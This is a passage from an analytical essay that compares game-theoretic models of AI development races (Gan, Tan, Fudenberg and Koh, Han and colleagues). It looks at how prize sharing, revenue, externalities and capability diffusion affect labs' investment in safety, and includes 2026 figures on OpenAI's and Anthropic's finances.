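Firms have the strongest reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. With three firms, e = 1, μ = 1 and public information, the AI works only a quarter of the time and each firm wins a third of the time, so each firm's expected share is one twelfth of the prize. Firms would do better to give the whole prize away if they value a donated dollar at more than about 8 cents.

There are good reasons to doubt that a real clause would work as well. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every firm joins, which protects firms that sign early but also lets any one firm block the agreement. A company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to ignore its promise, a problem that O'Keefe and colleagues discussed themselves. In the 2013 model, chance determines each firm's capability, so pledges have no effect on investment, but real investors might hesitate to fund a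 company that has promised away most of its largest possible profits.

### A cross-check with two states

Roussel and colleagues use the same quantity under another name. In their preprint, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W reflects hostility between the states, benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win becomes military power. Pausing is safe, while a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe is C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

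For two equally capable states and their lower setting for technological uncertainty, the formula in their appendix implies that a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ 2.59W − 1.

When the winner takes all (W = 1), pausing is the better choice only if C is at least 1.59. At W = 0.7 the threshold falls to 0.81, and below W = 0.39 pausing is better even at C = 0, where a catastrophe is only as bad as losing everything. A narrower spread therefore helps, as it does in the 2013 model. But if a state's rival is racing, C has to be much higher for the state to pause, at least 8.9 at W = 1 and 5.9 at W = 0.7. Between the two thresholds, whether the states pause or race depends on trust, so sharing the prize makes a pause possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee one.

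This only weakly confirms the 2013 result, because the two models share the most important premise here. Both assume that states that pause together lose nothing, since they keep their relative positions and lose no time.

### Putting a price on delay

Gan's working paper includes a penalty for delay. It models several AI labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real lab.

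A lab that spends more on capability research finishes the takeoff period sooner, so it receives its payoff sooner and has better odds of winning the prize. But it leaves less time for safety research before its models become powerful.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff. When one lab speeds up, the added danger therefore falls equally on all of them, so with three labs, each bears only a third of the expected loss it causes. The rest is the hazard externality, which a lab ignores when deciding how fast to go.

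The payoffs resemble those of a market with one leader and several survivors. Every lab that completes the takeoff period has a value B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value:

π = Π/(Π + NB),

where N is the number of labs. Gan assumes three labs and sets π at one half, so the winner ends up with 4B and each loser with B. In the terms of the 2013 model, e is 0.75.

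A logit contest determines who wins. Each lab's chance is proportional to exp(−κT), where T is the month in which it finishes and κ is the contest sensitivity. At the value Gan uses, 0.075 a month, finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. The chances depend only on the differences between finishing dates, so they don't change if every lab finishes a month earlier.

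Gan treats these percentages as chances of winning the whole prize, but the results would be the same if the labs divided the prize in these proportions, because a lab that is indifferent to risk values a guaranteed 55 percent of a market as highly as a 55 percent chance of all of it. AI companies that share a market therefore have little reason to race only if their shares depend weakly on speed. Even a single undivided prize causes no racing if κ is zero, because fast and slow labs are then equally likely to win it.

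### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Delay has two opposite effects on danger in this model. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but the labs' existing models stay in use longer and can do harm in the meantime. When labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, the extra knowledge from one more month reduces hazard by almost 11 percent, and the longer exposure adds about 2.6 percent. Gan calls the net reduction of 8.3 percent the value of a month, V. V is smaller when labs are already going slowly.

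Suppose that three labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month later, while the other two keep to their schedules.

1. The total hazard falls by V/N, because only one of the N labs has slowed down.
2. The lab waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 percent.
3. Its chance of winning the prize drops by about 1.7 percentage points. This costs it 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, or κ(N − 1)π/N in general.

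The lab accepts the delay if the saving in the first step is larger than the two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule that delays every lab by one month saves all of V and leaves each lab's odds unchanged. The only loss is from the wait, so the condition is V > r.

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle for a racing lab has three parts:

- 0.25 percent a month for discounting;
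- 0.50 percent for the hazard externality, (N − 1)r;
- 7.5 percent for the contest, κ(N − 1)π.

The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest part is business stealing, because a lab that arrives early takes chances of winning from its rivals. The industry gains nothing, since one of the labs will get the prize either way.

The next table shows what happens when the hurdle changes.

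| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as sensitive | 15.8 | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Racing, baseline | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest half as sensitive | 4.5 | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

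Doubling the contest sensitivity, κ, raises the probability of catastrophe by only 6 percentage points, because the labs run out of computing power to move into research. Halving κ lowers the probability by 26 points, to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share of industry value, π, has the same effect, because κ and π appear in the hurdle only as a product. A winner would then get twice as much as a loser instead of four times as much. A policy that pays the losers more therefore has the same effect on the labs' decisions as one that makes winning depend less on speed.

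Under the common rule in the bottom row, labs would almost stop capability research and take nearly six years to do what they could do in 18 months. This rule comes out as the best choice because the labs lose so little by waiting and Gan leaves out what customers lose. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, it would lower the catastrophe probability only to 47 percent.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

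Racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. Gan finds that the shares of this 69-point gap due to the contest for the prize and to the hazard externality depend on which is removed first.

| Removed first | Risk at the start | After the first removal | After both | Contest's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 75 | 12 | 6 | 91% |
| Hazard externality | 75 | 33 | 6 | 39% |

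Both percentages are correct. They differ because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. A month's head start in the contest is worth 2.5 percent of a lab's payoff. If the lab bore the full cost of the danger it causes, it would accept a delay that saved slightly more than that. Because it bears only a third of the cost, the delay must save more than 7.5 percent. Most of the danger requires both the externality and the contest, so removing either one eliminates the part they produce together. That part is attributed to whichever is removed first.

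Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent. The average treats the two causes evenly, but the separate figures are more useful for policy. A government that made winning independent of speed would remove most of the danger even if it did nothing about the externality. If the labs already had to pay for the harm they might cause to each other, the same policy would achieve less than half as much.

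### What the numbers assume

The contest matters so much in these results partly because of how Gan chose its strength. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent risk from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal that favors a limit on risk enforced by independent assessors. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Gan then assumed the discount rate, the prize's share of industry value and, most importantly, that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research.

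At that level of research, another month of delay would save 8.3 percent of hazard. Discounting and the hazard externality explain why a lab would turn down a saving of up to 0.75 percent, and Gan set κ so that the contest accounts for the difference. The contest part is therefore a residual that includes every other reason labs might have for hurrying, such as needing revenue to pay for their data centers, distrusting a particular rival, or thinking that the danger is much smaller than 75 percent.

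The last possibility makes a large difference. Gan repeats the exercise with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed, and the labs still spend half of their computing power on research. Delay now reduces the hazard by only 1.7 percent a month, so the contest has to explain only about 1 percent. That implies a κ of roughly 0.01, so a one-year head start improves a lab's odds by about 12 percent instead of multiplying them by 2.5. The AI market is the same in both cases, but assuming a higher danger implies a stronger contest, because only a strong contest could make labs run such a risk.

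The contest's share of the gap also falls, to 69 percent if one removes the contest first and 20 percent if one removes the externality first. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, Gan's method no longer works, because discounting and the externality push the labs beyond 50 percent research even without any reward for being ahead. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed, for which the risk should be higher. Still, labs whose own estimates were that low would race in this model even if the prize were a lottery.

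The length of the takeoff period matters less. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and varies the full-speed takeoff period between nine months and three years, removing the contest first always closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap. But all of these versions assume that labs receive nothing until the end and that computing power given to customers earns a lab no money.

### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a narrower decision. Two states or companies each have an AI they could deploy today, and each must decide whether to go first or let the other do so. Tan's draft contains no estimates for real AI systems, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

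The AI has a value A. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses D. The leader pays an investment cost k to deploy it, and the follower receives a share S of the value without paying anything.

- The leader can expect (1 − S)pA − (1 − p)D − k.
- The follower can expect SpA − (1 − p)D.

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. If a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. Leading is better as soon as

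A > k/((1 − 2S)p),

no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It implies that a player may deploy an AI although it expects to lose by doing so, since it would lose even more if the other side deployed first. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region.

Sharing the prize raises the value at which racing begins. The table uses p = 0.9 and D = 40, with all values in multiples of the investment cost. The last column shows the value at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Tan calls this the social optimum, but it covers only the two players.

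| Follower's share (S) | Racing begins at | Leader breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 44% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the winner takes the whole prize, the two players deploy any AI worth more than 1.1, although doing so leaves them worse off until its value reaches 10. This range of harmful deployment, between 1.1 and 10, shrinks steadily as the follower's share of the prize grows, and disappears when that share reaches about 44 percent. The share needed to eliminate the range gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse.

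Modest sharing achieves little. At 20 percent, the range in which the leader expects a loss is even slightly wider than at zero, because the leader keeps less and needs a more valuable AI to break even. At exactly 50 percent, the problem is instead too much delay. The follower gets as much as the leader without paying for the investment, so neither player wants to go first, even with an AI that would benefit both. Tan considers this delay acceptable when the alternative might be extinction.

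The cancellation effect depends on the strong assumption that someone will deploy the AI now, with the same risk, whatever the player decides. A player that could lower the total risk by waiting would have to take D into account. Tan acknowledges that mutual restraint can be stable in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, where players choose before the race starts, if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The labs in Gan's model also respond to danger, although each bears only a third of the loss it causes. Tan's result therefore applies better to the last moments of a race than to the years before it.

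Things get worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own AI is safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.85. It then expects going first to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. With D at 40, this is worth 2, twice the cost of the investment, so the player would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium and derives it for an undivided prize. The same calculation with equal shares gives almost the same answer, because the player wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rival's AI, not to win the rival's profits. Sharing the prize therefore does not remove the reason to hurry, as in the private-information case of the 2013 model.

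Tan also considers requiring the leader to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if the deployed system was unsafe. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, the leader would forfeit the deposit for deploying without independent safety certification. The deposit would prevent the cancellation, because only the leader risks it. With an undivided prize, it would have to be twice D to stop all deployment that harms the two players together, which no company or state could afford if D is a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit works better when the prize is also shared. In the example, a deposit of 10 alone moves the start of racing from 1.1 to 2.2. Adding a follower's share of 40 percent moves it to 11, just above the point where deployment is worthwhile for both.

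### Underinvestment without a prize

In Gan's baseline, three labs that can't win a prize by being fast still run a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, twice the risk under a common rule. Each lab gets its own payoff earlier by speeding up, while the added danger falls on all three. This part of underinvestment doesn't depend on the prize, so neither a windfall clause nor a more even market would remove it.

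This result depends on the cost of delay, r. The hazard externality adds (N − 1)r to a lab's hurdle, so it adds nothing if r is zero. In a race where delay has no cost, such as the 2013 model without information, a small enough prize spread can therefore lead to complete safety. The 12 percent in Gan's model is low because r is only 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. If r were 1 percent a month, the hurdle without a contest would be 3 percent. That is slightly above the 2.75 percent hurdle in the earlier table, which corresponds to a 33 percent risk of catastrophe, so the labs would run a risk of more than a third even with no prize for speed. A common rule would also allow faster development in that case, since its hurdle would rise to 1 percent, but the labs would still go faster than they would jointly choose.

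## Revenue earned throughout development

The labs in Gan's model earn nothing until the takeoff period ends, but real developers sell subscriptions and access to their models as soon as they release them. This suggests an objection to race models in general. A catastrophe would end a profitable company's income, so the company should become more careful as its business grows.

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 working paper by Fudenberg and Koh, is a good test of this argument because its model has no prize or finish line. Two firms earn flow profit, which arrives continuously instead of in one payment at the end. The paper is pure theory, and its numbers are illustrative.

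### A model with profits and no prize

Both firms develop the same technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any moment but cannot start again. Technology is measured by time spent developing it, so a firm that stops after four years stays at level 4 and continues to sell what it has built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

The hazard depends only on the frontier, meaning the level of the more advanced firm. A trailing firm adds no danger because its rival has already passed safely through the same levels. The hazard never falls as the frontier advances, but it disappears once both firms have stopped, because the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

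These assumptions favor the objection. If both firms stop, they keep their customers forever and face no further risk, so income should make them careful here if it does so anywhere.

### Why the size of the profit cancels

Suppose the rival has already stopped and the remaining firm considers developing a little longer. It earns π a year and discounts the future at a rate r, so a permanent income of π is worth π/r today. Let g be the proportional gain in profit from developing further, per year, and let h be the hazard per year. Over a short time dt:

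- the firm's permanent income rises by gπ dt, which is worth gπ dt/r;
- with probability h dt the firm loses everything, at an expected cost of hπ dt/r.

The firm therefore continues as long as

g > h.

Both the gain and the cost contain π/r, which cancels, so the decision to continue doesn't depend on how much a firm already earns. Suppose one firm earns $1 billion a year and another earns $100 billion. Another year of development would raise either firm's profit by 20 percent, and the hazard is 10 percent a year. The small firm can gain $200 million a year and has roughly a one in ten chance of losing $1 billion a year, so it continues. Both amounts are a hundred times larger for the large firm, so it continues too.

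The discount rate also cancels out, so patient firms stop at the same point as impatient ones. Impatience mattered in Gan's model because delay postponed a lab's payoff, but here a firm already has its income when it stops.

Revenue does give a firm something to lose, as the objection says, but it also gives the firm proportionally more to gain from every improvement. The decision therefore depends only on how profit grows with capability, not on how large it is. A firm becomes careful when better technology no longer adds much to its profit.

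Income that doesn't depend on AI makes a company more careful, provided a catastrophe would destroy that income too. If a company earns $10 billion from AI and $90 billion from something else, an advance that raises its AI profit by 20 percent raises its total profit by only 2 percent. It therefore stops at a hazard of 2 percent, while a company with only AI income would stop at 20 percent. Google, with its advertising, resembles this company more than Anthropic does, although AI may threaten the advertising business too.

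A larger market can also make firms more cautious, depending on why it is larger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms sell the same product and use better technology to cut their costs. Doubling the number of customers doubles both firms' profits but does not change when they stop development. If customers become willing to pay more, the firms stop earlier, because their margins are already wide and a further cost cut raises profits proportionally less. When the initial cost is 1 and the most any customer would pay is 5, the paper's formula gives an upper limit on development of 0.59. Raising that maximum to 7 lowers the limit to 0.25, and at 9 the firms stop at once.

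Losses other than profit have a less welcome effect. In the worst catastrophes, the people who run the company would die too. Adding a loss D that is the same at every level of profit changes the rule to

g > h(1 + rD/π).

If r is 5 percent, g is 20 percent and D is $1 trillion, a firm that earns $10 billion a year stops once the hazard reaches 3.3 percent, while a firm that earns $100 billion a year continues until 13.3 percent. The richer firm accepts more risk because D is smaller relative to what it can gain.

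### How far two firms carry the frontier

When both firms are still developing, each firm's best choice depends on when it expects the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh first study the case in which each firm immediately sees when the other stops. They prove that the frontier then always ends up between two limits.

The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival had just frozen its technology. While both firms are developing, the rival keeps pace, so the firm gains less from each step than it would under that belief. Once the hazard outweighs even the gain from developing alone, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at the upper limit, the other will see this and do the same.

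The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting level. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from improving, so whichever firm develops longest has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. This assumption is plausible when firms compete for market share, because a firm far ahead already has most of the customers and can win few more.

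The firms cannot simply agree to stop together below the upper limit, because both know that a firm would gain by continuing alone for a while after its rival stopped there. Either both stop at the upper limit, or one stops early and the other goes somewhat further but still stops before the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms divide a fixed flow of income through a logit contest with a contest sensitivity of 0.3. A firm one year ahead gets 57 percent of the income, and a firm five years ahead gets 82 percent. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.01t a year when the frontier is at level t, so it starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of development.

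In this example, better technology never increases the firms' total income, so a firm profits from development only by taking business from its rivals. Development also creates danger, so the firms would stop at once if they decided jointly.

If they decide separately, a firm with market share S has a proportional gain of 0.3(1 − S) from advancing.

- **Upper limit.** Level firms have half the market each, so the gain is 0.15. The hazard reaches 0.15 at t = 15.
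- **Lower limit.** With the rival stuck at level 0, the gain is 0.3/(exp(0.3t) + 1). It falls as the firm's share grows, and it meets the hazard at about t = 5.2, where both are 0.052.

The hazard accumulated on the way to level T is 0.005T², so the cumulative risk of catastrophe is 13 percent at the lower limit and 68 percent at the upper limit.

Where the frontier stops between these limits depends on the discount rate and on which firm is expected to stop first. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the firm that both expect to stop first stops at about 11, and its rival stops at just over 12. The firm that stops first accepts a 41 percent market share in return for a shorter period of danger. By then the firms have run a 53 percent risk of destroying the market, without having made it any larger.

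In Fudenberg and Koh's own logit example, by contrast, better technology also increases the income to be divided. At one of their settings, this income grows at a rate of 30 percent per unit of development, and the contest sensitivity is 1. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The table compares the two examples, whose risks are comparable even though their technology scales are not.

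| | Fixed income: level | Fixed income: risk | Growing income: level | Growing income: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint choice | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 5.2 | 13% | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 15 | 68% | 3.5 | 78% |

When income grows, even firms that decide jointly accept a 22 percent risk, because progress makes both richer. Competition at least doubles that risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at these settings, both firms go all the way to the upper limit when one is expected to stop first.

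The equilibrium differs from the joint choice because of the contest. If the contest's sensitivity were zero, a lead would win no customers, and both limits in the growing-income example would fall to 1.0, where the firms would stop if they chose jointly. Revenue during development therefore causes no underinvestment in safety as long as it doesn't depend on being ahead. Gan's labs went too fast even without a contest because of the hazard externality, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the last firm still developing can end the danger by stopping, so it weighs the whole hazard against its gain.

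Greater sensitivity widens the gap between the limits. In the fixed-income example, doubling it to 0.6 raises the upper limit from 15 to 30, where a catastrophe is almost certain. The lower limit falls slightly, from 5.2 to 4.3, because when sensitivity is high, a firm that is far ahead soon has nearly the whole market and little left to gain.

### Revenue on the way to a prize

A developer can also earn revenue now and hope for a prize later. The Anh Han and three co-authors modeled this combination in *To regulate or not*. Two teams divide a market benefit, here called b, in every round. The first team to complete W rounds also wins a prize B, which the teams split if they finish together. A careful team pays a cost c for precautions in each round and works at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing and works at a higher speed s. With probability p, a disaster wipes out everything the careless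 team earned during the race, while a careful rival keeps its earnings.

The length of the race determines which reward matters more. In the standard setting, market revenue (b) is 4 a round and the prize (B) is 10,000. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market revenue. Over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 a round, and the teams can practically ignore it. Total market revenue equals the prize at 2,500 rounds.

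Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whatever strategy earns more, not that they calculate their best choice. A strategy prevails if it does better on average against equal numbers of careful and careless rivals.

In a short race, a careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. It also finishes s times sooner, which counts in its favor because the model measures earnings per round. Its average earnings are 3s(1 − p) times those of a careful team, so careful teams prevail only if

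p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The teams would be better off if all of them were careful when p > 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent and the other is 78 percent. When the probability of disaster lies between the two, the teams become careless by copying each other, although they would all earn more if they all took care. The income from the market does not prevent this underinvestment in safety.

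In a long race, the market decides. Speed no longer matters to the teams jointly, because two equally fast teams split the market evenly however fast they are. What counts is the cost of precautions and the probability f of detection, which costs a careless team its income for that round. Universal care is better for the teams if

p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − f²)).

If carelessness never comes to light, careful teams prevail above

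p = (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1))/(b(1 + 3s)).

A longer formula covers other values of f. The table gives the thresholds in percent for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The last column uses a variant from the paper's supplement, in which a careless team's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings.

| Race | Detection (f) | Care is jointly better above | Careful teams prevail above | Same, if disaster hits both |
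|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Any | 33 | 78 | 78 |
| Long | 0 | 50 | 64 | 74 |
| Long | 10 | 49 | 56 | 70 |
| Long | 30 | 45 | 34 | 54 |
| Long | 50 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Without detection, careless teams still prevail too often in a long race, although the problem is smaller than in a short one. When the chance of detection is 30 percent, careful teams prevail too often instead. They prevail once the probability of disaster passes 34 percent, but the teams would earn more by all being careless until it reaches 45 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking when the probability is between 34 and 45 percent.

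That advice depends on precautions being very expensive. At c = 1, they use up half of what each team earns from the market. If they cost 0.2, the joint threshold at 30 percent detection drops from 45 percent to 1 percent, leaving almost no range in which teams are too careful. The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the teams.

The last column is more relevant to a global catastrophe. At 30 percent detection, the threshold for careful teams to prevail rises from 34 to 54 percent, above the joint threshold of 45 percent, so the teams are again too careless. Having revenue to lose makes a developer careful only if its own care protects that revenue. A company's care protects its revenue well from a scandal over its own product, but poorly from a disaster that a rival may cause anyway.

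Han and colleagues also include teams that start careful and then copy their rival's last move. In a long race with personal disasters, these teams prevail at half the joint threshold, or 25 percent without detection, because a careless rival can exploit them only once.

The results also depend on which teams compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same game on networks in which each team competes only with its neighbors. Arranging the teams in a regular grid changed little. When a few teams had very many connections, carelessness became much less common in both short and long races, so the researchers suggested that regulators could influence the whole population through those few teams. However, the handful of companies at the frontier of AI all compete with each other, so the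 original version, in which all teams do the same, probably describes them better.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

Both companies have large and fast-growing revenues. The following quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited and in billions of dollars.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | about 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Revenue, third quarter | about 10 | 17.0 |
| Operating result, second quarter | −10.1 | +1.0 |
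| Operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | −0.6 |

OpenAI's numbers come from press accounts of an investor presentation, summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its numbers in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in, while Anthropic roughly broke even.

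Anthropic's net loss looks much worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, a substantial part of it reflects changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and of related contracts. When the company becomes more valuable, these claims on it do too, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

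OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. In a July presentation, the company projected a total cash outflow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Outsiders have reason to treat such projections with caution. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

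Fudenberg and Koh's rule doesn't apply directly to a company that is losing money, because a percentage gain on a negative profit is meaningless. The closest equivalent is the profit the company would make if it stopped developing new models and only sold the ones it had. Operating results don't show this profit separately, because they combine the cost of serving customers with the cost of research. If this profit is small, almost any advance is a large percentage gain. A firm that would earn $1 billion a year after stopping, and could add $5 billion a year by continuing, has a g of 500 percent. Under the rule, it would continue even if a catastrophe within the year were almost certain.

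OpenAI's forecast suggests how much risk fast growth can justify to a company that cares only about profit. To such a company, a one-third chance of tripling its income is worth as much as keeping its present income for certain. If profit grew as fast as the forecast revenue, and only better models could produce that growth, the company would accept up to a two-thirds risk of catastrophe in a single year. The real limit should be much lower, because OpenAI could also gain customers with its existing models.

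Long-term contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Fixed obligations increase the percentage effect of an advance on profit, while a steady side business reduces it. Suppose a firm's existing products bring in $20 billion a year after running costs, and it owes $15 billion a year under old contracts. An advance that adds 10 percent to the $20 billion raises its profit from $5 billion to $7 billion, or by 40 percent.

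Investors are paying mainly for later profits. Dina reports that Anthropic was trading at a value of about $1.4 trillion in early December, while OpenAI was trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, a company worth $1.4 trillion has to earn the equivalent of $140 billion a year in profit forever, which is twice Anthropic's current annual revenue before subtracting any costs.

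For companies in this position, the distant payoff works much like the prize in a race model. They have little profit to lose today and much to gain if they are still at the frontier when large profits arrive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing similarly, saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to speed up its research may advance its models faster than its safety work.

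Anthropic may not act purely to maximize profit. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz notes, however, that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down on its own.

The size of these expected profits doesn't show how companies will divide them. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their valuations should not be within 20 percent of each other. But even if the valuations were equal, investors could be expecting either a shared market or a single winner, because half of a market is worth about as much to them as an even chance of all of it.

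## How quickly rivals catch up

Being at the frontier when large profits arrive is worth more to a company if its rivals can't soon copy what got it there. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and rivals having it too. Diffusion here means the spread of capabilities between developers, which changes how far ahead the leader is. It differs from adoption, in which customers start using a technology, and which affects the race only indirectly, through revenue. When a hospital subscribes to an AI model, for example, the developer earns revenue, but no other developer gets closer to the frontier.

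When AI capabilities spread quickly to rivals, a lead is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners to get one. But a careful leader also has less time to spend on safety, and more developers become able to cause a catastrophe.

The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues contains the first two effects. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the prize spread. If the losers can copy the winner's AI soon after the race, losing is less bad for them, which lowers e and makes the leader safer. If they can also copy the leader during the race, Δ falls as well, which makes the leader less safe. When diffusion halves both Δ and e, the leader's safety stays the same.

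### How capabilities spread

A leader's capabilities reach rivals through published research, open weights, staff moves, training on the leader's outputs and independent rediscovery. The leader can close only some of these routes.

Published research is the oldest route for knowledge to reach rivals, and Google's transformer paper is the best-known example. Knowledge also spreads through people. Meicen Sun's opinion piece *Winners Can't Take All in AI* cites a study of 350,000 scientists and five million AI papers, which found that American and Chinese scientists have more impact when they write papers together. Sun attributes much of this to migration, since many Chinese scientists who trained in the United States keep working with their former colleagues after they return home. The study measures the influence of papers, so it doesn't show how many months sooner either route lets rivals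 catch up.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, so releasing one gives rivals a finished product to build on. After release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

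Companies that keep their weights secret can still lose knowledge through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their models' answers. Distillation may have limits, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test using 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse than the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A developer can copy only what a rival model's answers contain, and if closed models refuse to help attack software, their answers contain little about how to do it.

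A leader has the least control over whether rivals rediscover its methods independently. Releasing a model can show rivals that an approach works even if the developer keeps the method secret, as happened with OpenAI's o1. The developer could prevent this by keeping the model itself secret, but then it couldn't sell the model.

### If every lab published at once

Gan considers the extreme case of no lag at all. Every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from one shared frontier. This removes both of the forces that make labs in this model go faster than they would jointly choose:

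- The contest disappears because a lab's research moves every lab's finishing date by the same amount. With three labs, each wins the prize a third of the time, however much research it does.
- The hazard externality disappears because a lab that holds back now slows all three labs. It therefore weighs the whole reduction in danger against the cost of waiting, instead of a third of it.

Labs then slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent, compared with 12 percent if only the contest were removed.

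These are illustrative numbers from a working paper, and the result also depends on the assumption that research affects a lab only through danger and timing. If research also cost money, each lab would pay in full for findings that all three could use, and might do less research than they would jointly choose. Economists usually count this as a drawback of free copying, but it would matter little here because the labs would jointly choose to do almost no research anyway.

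Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late has a head start until then, which brings back part of the contest. Labs also keep some research private, which gives each lab its own reason to speed up again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. A foreign developer could use everything the domestic labs publish and add its own unpublished research.

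### What a few months are worth

Most real cases lie between secrecy and immediate publication. Suppose every finding reaches rivals after a fixed lag, so no lab can be ahead by more than that lag. The table shows how much a lab could gain from the largest possible lead over two rivals that are level with each other. The calculations use Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 a month and a winner's payoff four times a loser's.

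| Lead (months) | Chance of the prize (%) | Gain in expected payoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 12 | 55 | 33 |
| 24 | 75 | 63 |

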